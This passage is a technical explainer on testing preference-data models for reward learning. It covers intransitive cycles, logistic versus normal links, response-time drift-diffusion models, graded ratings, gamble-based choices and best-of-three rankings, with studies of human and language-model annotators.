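Most preference datasets don't contain triangles, because a response usually appears in only one comparison. Even three answers to the same question may not be enough to test for cycles. As *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) points out, if B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can produce a cycle.

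With many triangles, a developer could still test the product rule using one label per pair. The rule's two sides are the probabilities of the two possible cycles, so under a logistic link both cycles should be equally common. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 2 and 4 and annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Then in 4.7% of triangles the worst response beats the best while the other two results are as expected, and the reverse cycle occurs in 2.3%. To tell the two cycles apart, the developer would have to order the responses in each triangle by something other than the labels, such as an existing reward model's scores.

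*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides a rare dataset with repeated labels for the same comparison. It has 25 human labels on each of 500 pairs of responses, with ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. If the true probability of choosing one response is 70%, an estimate from 25 labels has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so any test would have to pool many pairs. The ten pairs for a prompt also may not include any triangles, which are sets of three responses all compared with one another.

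### Evidence about people

The median condition fails if most people's choices form a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that under some experimental conditions people make consistent and predictable intransitive choices between options with several attributes. For example, an annotator might choose the clearer of two responses when they differ by one factual error, but the more accurate one when they differ by two. If A, B and C contain 0, 1 and 2 errors and each is clearer than the one before, this annotator prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

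People's choices can depart from a common link when some pairs of options are more similar than others. Under a common link, a given difference in value would always produce the same error rate. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) credits Amos Tversky and Edward Russo with a 1969 proof that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a form of independence. In pairwise choice, this independence means that if A is chosen over C more often than B is, A can't be chosen over D less often than B is. Similarity between options can break this rule. In the theory presented in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), two options with a given difference in value are easier to compare when they share more features, or when one is closer to being better in every respect. Measures based on this theory predicted errors and inconsistency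 in experiments on binary choice.

People also change their answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses that differed in how a language model used its memory of the user, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If every comparison were equally difficult and the two choices were independent, each person would be picking the response they usually prefer 80% of the time. Participants made the same choice again for 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first rated one response "much better", and 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 standard errors. Some of the noise in preference data therefore comes from inconsistency within each person, though the study is too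 small to show how it varies with the reward gap.

### Tests on comparisons of language models

Language models often replace human annotators, and their choices also contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judged long answers to questions. These rates alone don't contradict any of the assumptions, because noise can produce cycles. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' preferences among films, sets out a better design. It compares the observed share of cycles with the shares that coin tosses and a fitted Bradley-Terry model produce on the same pairs, with the same number of labels per pair.

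Makur and Singh applied their test to human votes from a public leaderboard of language models. They split the data at random many times and counted how often the test statistic exceeded a threshold that it would exceed 5% of the time if the choice model were correct. About 10% of the splits exceeded it when the data covered only a few language models, and about 60% did when it covered 21. The normal link also fitted worse as the number of language models grew, though it fitted well for the nine with the most data.

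The misfit could have causes other than the shape of the link. Makur and Singh kept track of which response came first, so a preference for the first position would also produce misfit. Leaderboard data also average over prompts, so overall win rates may not follow a logistic curve even if choices on each prompt do. This can happen, for example, when one language model is better at mathematics and another at poetry.

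Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million comparisons of 129 language models. For most datasets, they fitted ratings on one part of the data and checked whether adding these ratings as extra features improved predictions on the rest. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the extra features can help only by chance. They rejected the model on all eight datasets. For the language models, they used different extra features and found a p-value of 0.001.

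### Whether the shape of the link matters

Despite these rejections, the Bradley-Terry model often predicts well. Tang and colleagues compared rating methods by their average logistic loss on the next result. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693. The table includes Hearthstone, an online card game, for contrast.

| Method | Assumption | Language models | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|---|
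| Elo | One rating each, logistic link | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| TrueSkill | One rating each, normal link | 0.6611 | 0.6894 |
| Elo2k | Several ratings each, cycles allowed | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| Pairwise | A separate win rate for every pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

On both datasets, changing the link made almost no difference, though Elo and TrueSkill also update their ratings differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the link. Allowing cycles helped in Hearthstone but not with the language models. Tang and colleagues attribute the success of simple methods to the shortage of data per competitor, which makes estimating a complex model produce larger errors than assuming a wrong one.

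In 1990 the statistician Hal Stern showed in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* that the logistic and normal links belong to one family, which gave him reason to expect that the link would matter little. In this family, two competitors score points at random times, at rates that reflect their strengths, and the first to reach $r$ points wins. With $r = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, and as $r$ grows it approaches the normal one. In the earlier example, where the two links predicted that A would beat C 85.7% and 86.5% of the time, $r = 2$ gives 86.1%. Hamilton and colleagues cite Stern's 1992 paper, *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?*, to support their remark that the fitted models are usually very similar.

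This similarity applies to predicted probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the data. It is much less reassuring about rewards, because a wrong link can still distort large reward gaps and, when coverage is uneven, reverse a ranking, as described earlier.

Other links differ from the logistic link far more than the normal one does. If 10% of answers are random and the two neighbouring gaps are both 2, the product rule predicts that the best response beats the worst 96.6% of the time, but the true rate is 93.4%. If we knew the other probabilities, about 230 comparisons of the best with the worst would make this difference two standard errors. The difference between the logistic and normal predictions above would take several thousand.

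Stern's comparison also assumes that one link applies to every pair. If similar options are easier to compare, no common link can fit. Intransitive choices are a worse problem. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that the estimated ratings then depend on who plays whom.

### Response times

The time an annotator takes can show how strong a preference is. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this to infer which option is better without assuming a shape for the noise. Let $v$ be the momentary advantage of A over B in an annotator's mind, with an average of $r(A) - r(B)$. The annotator chooses A if $v$ is positive, and decides faster when $v$ is further from zero. Choices of A made before a given time limit are then those with $v$ above some cutoff $c$, and choices of B made before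 it are those with $v$ below $-c$. Since

$$r(A) - r(B) = \int_0^\infty \big(P(v > c) - P(v < -c)\big)\, dc,$$

A must have the higher reward if it is ahead at every time limit.

In the earlier case, 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. If A's supporters prefer it by 5 and B's supporters prefer B by 1, A leads among the fast choices and stays ahead as slower ones are counted, so A has the higher average value. If A's supporters prefer it by 1 and B's by 5, B leads among the fast choices, and A leads only once the slow ones are counted. In this second case, the response times don't show which option has the higher average value, but they are a reason not to trust the majority. The method assumes that everyone converts strength of preference into speed in the same way. Slow readers and long responses would break this assumption, unless the developer could measure reading time separately.

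The drift-diffusion model makes stronger assumptions. A running total of evidence starts at zero and changes at an average rate equal to the reward gap $\Delta$, plus random noise. The annotator chooses when the total reaches 1/2 or −1/2. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that without the times this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The average time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}.$$

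If we record a choice as 1 or −1, its average is $\tanh(\Delta/2)$, and dividing it by the average decision time gives $2\Delta$. Decision times are most useful for large gaps. When the gap rises from 4 to 6, the better response's win rate rises only from 98.2% to 99.75%, but the average decision time falls by 31%.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this relationship to adapt a reward model to new people from a few examples in the model's input. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this adaptation, and that adding response times can make it possible. The result assumes that each type of person is represented by several annotators with the same reward function.

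Response times can also help distinguish whether an annotator is accurate because the gap is large or because they are careful. Suppose a careful annotator waits until the total reaches 1 or −1. At a gap of 1, they choose the better response 88.1% of the time, the same as a normal annotator at a gap of 2, but they take four times as long as that annotator. This could help put poems and proofs on one scale. But the diffusion model implies the logistic link, so response times help only if both that link and the timing model are right.

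### Ratings of strength

Annotators can also say how much better a response is. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models for graded answers such as weak, moderate and strong preference. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with only two possible answers.

Grades can reveal the sizes of gaps even when the link is unknown. For the three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, choices alone show only that the second gap is larger than the first. Suppose the link is symmetric and annotators say "much better" whenever their momentary preference exceeds a fixed cutoff. They say it about the best response in 50% of its comparisons with the middle one, so that gap equals the cutoff. The middle response beats the worst in 73.1% of their comparisons, including the 26.9% in which annotators call it "much better". Because 26.9% is 100% minus 73.1%, symmetry puts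 this gap halfway between zero and the cutoff. The second gap is therefore twice the first.

The argument requires a common link and the same cutoff for every annotator and prompt. Otherwise, someone who rarely says "much better" would seem to see smaller gaps. Numerical ratings allow a more direct check. *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* (2024) starts from the usual assumption that the average rating of each pair is a difference between two scores, so average ratings of 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C imply 4 for A over C. If the scale stops at 3, even consistent annotators would fail this check because they can't give a 4.

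### Choices between gambles

A choice can include chance on purpose. Offer the annotator the middle of three responses for certain, or a gamble that gives the best response with probability $q$ and the worst otherwise. If people care about expected reward, the gamble is exactly as good as the certain response when

$$q = \frac{r(\text{middle}) - r(\text{worst})}{r(\text{best}) - r(\text{worst})}.$$

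Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 3 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward equals a certain reward of 1 when $q = 1/3$. The developer can find this point by varying $q$ until annotators take the gamble half the time. This requires only the median condition, so the noise can have a different shape at every $q$. The method therefore recovers relative reward gaps that ordinary comparisons can't identify without a common link.

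Gambles also let us compare reward gaps across prompts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the annotator receives a poem or a proof. One option pairs the better poem with the worse proof, and the other pairs the worse poem with the better proof. If the annotator chooses the first option more than half the time, the reward gap between the poems is larger than the gap between the proofs.

The method assumes that people weigh rewards by their probabilities. Shubatt and Yang's theory of errors also covers choices between lotteries, so using lotteries brings its own difficulties. An annotator may also struggle to imagine receiving a one-third chance of a good essay.

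### Choosing the best of three

Asking people to choose the best of three responses gives information about the noise that no number of pairwise comparisons can provide. Gumbel noise produces a logistic link, and so does its mirror image, because reversing the sign of both noise terms leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged. If one response beats each of two equally good rivals 80% of the time, people choose it as the best of the three 66.7% of the time with Gumbel noise and 71.1% with mirrored noise. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) belongs to a line of work on when data cannot distinguish such models.

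Correlated noise is the more important case. *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, by Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis, Farina and Mohammadpour, proves that in a probit model, best-of-three choices can identify the correlations that pairwise comparisons leave unknown. For example, if responses A, B and C have equal average rewards, each wins half of its comparisons with either of the others, whatever the correlations. But if B and C are near-copies whose values have a correlation of 0.9, and A is independent of both, A is the best of the three 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% if all three are independent.

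Pairwise comparisons alone don't give enough information to identify the model. For three responses, after fixing the level and scale, the model has two unknown average rewards and two unknowns for the noise, but pairs give only three probabilities. The six rankings give five independent probabilities, and best-of-three choices together with pairs determine all of them. The proof first uses the pairs to find each gap in average reward relative to its noise, then uses the three-way probabilities to find the correlations between the differences in noise. For more than three responses, it joins triples that share a pair, using the fact that the noise for the shared pair must be the same in both.

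If the noise is normally distributed, this separates the size of a gap from the amount of noise without requiring a common link, which would resolve the case of the typo and the essays. The theorem treats each response as a separate item with its own average, so it doesn't directly cover a neural reward model that sees most responses only once.

Three-way choices also help when annotators are of different types, a problem Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) study for language models. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the general result that pairwise choices can't identify the types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. But if annotators choose the best of all three, nobody picks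 B in the first case, while a third of them do in the second.

Developers could get similar information from pairs by recording which annotator made each choice. In the divided population, but not the mixed one, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. These data still need careful interpretation, because different noise correlations can remain equivalent even when each judge compares several pairs, as Tsai shows in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*.
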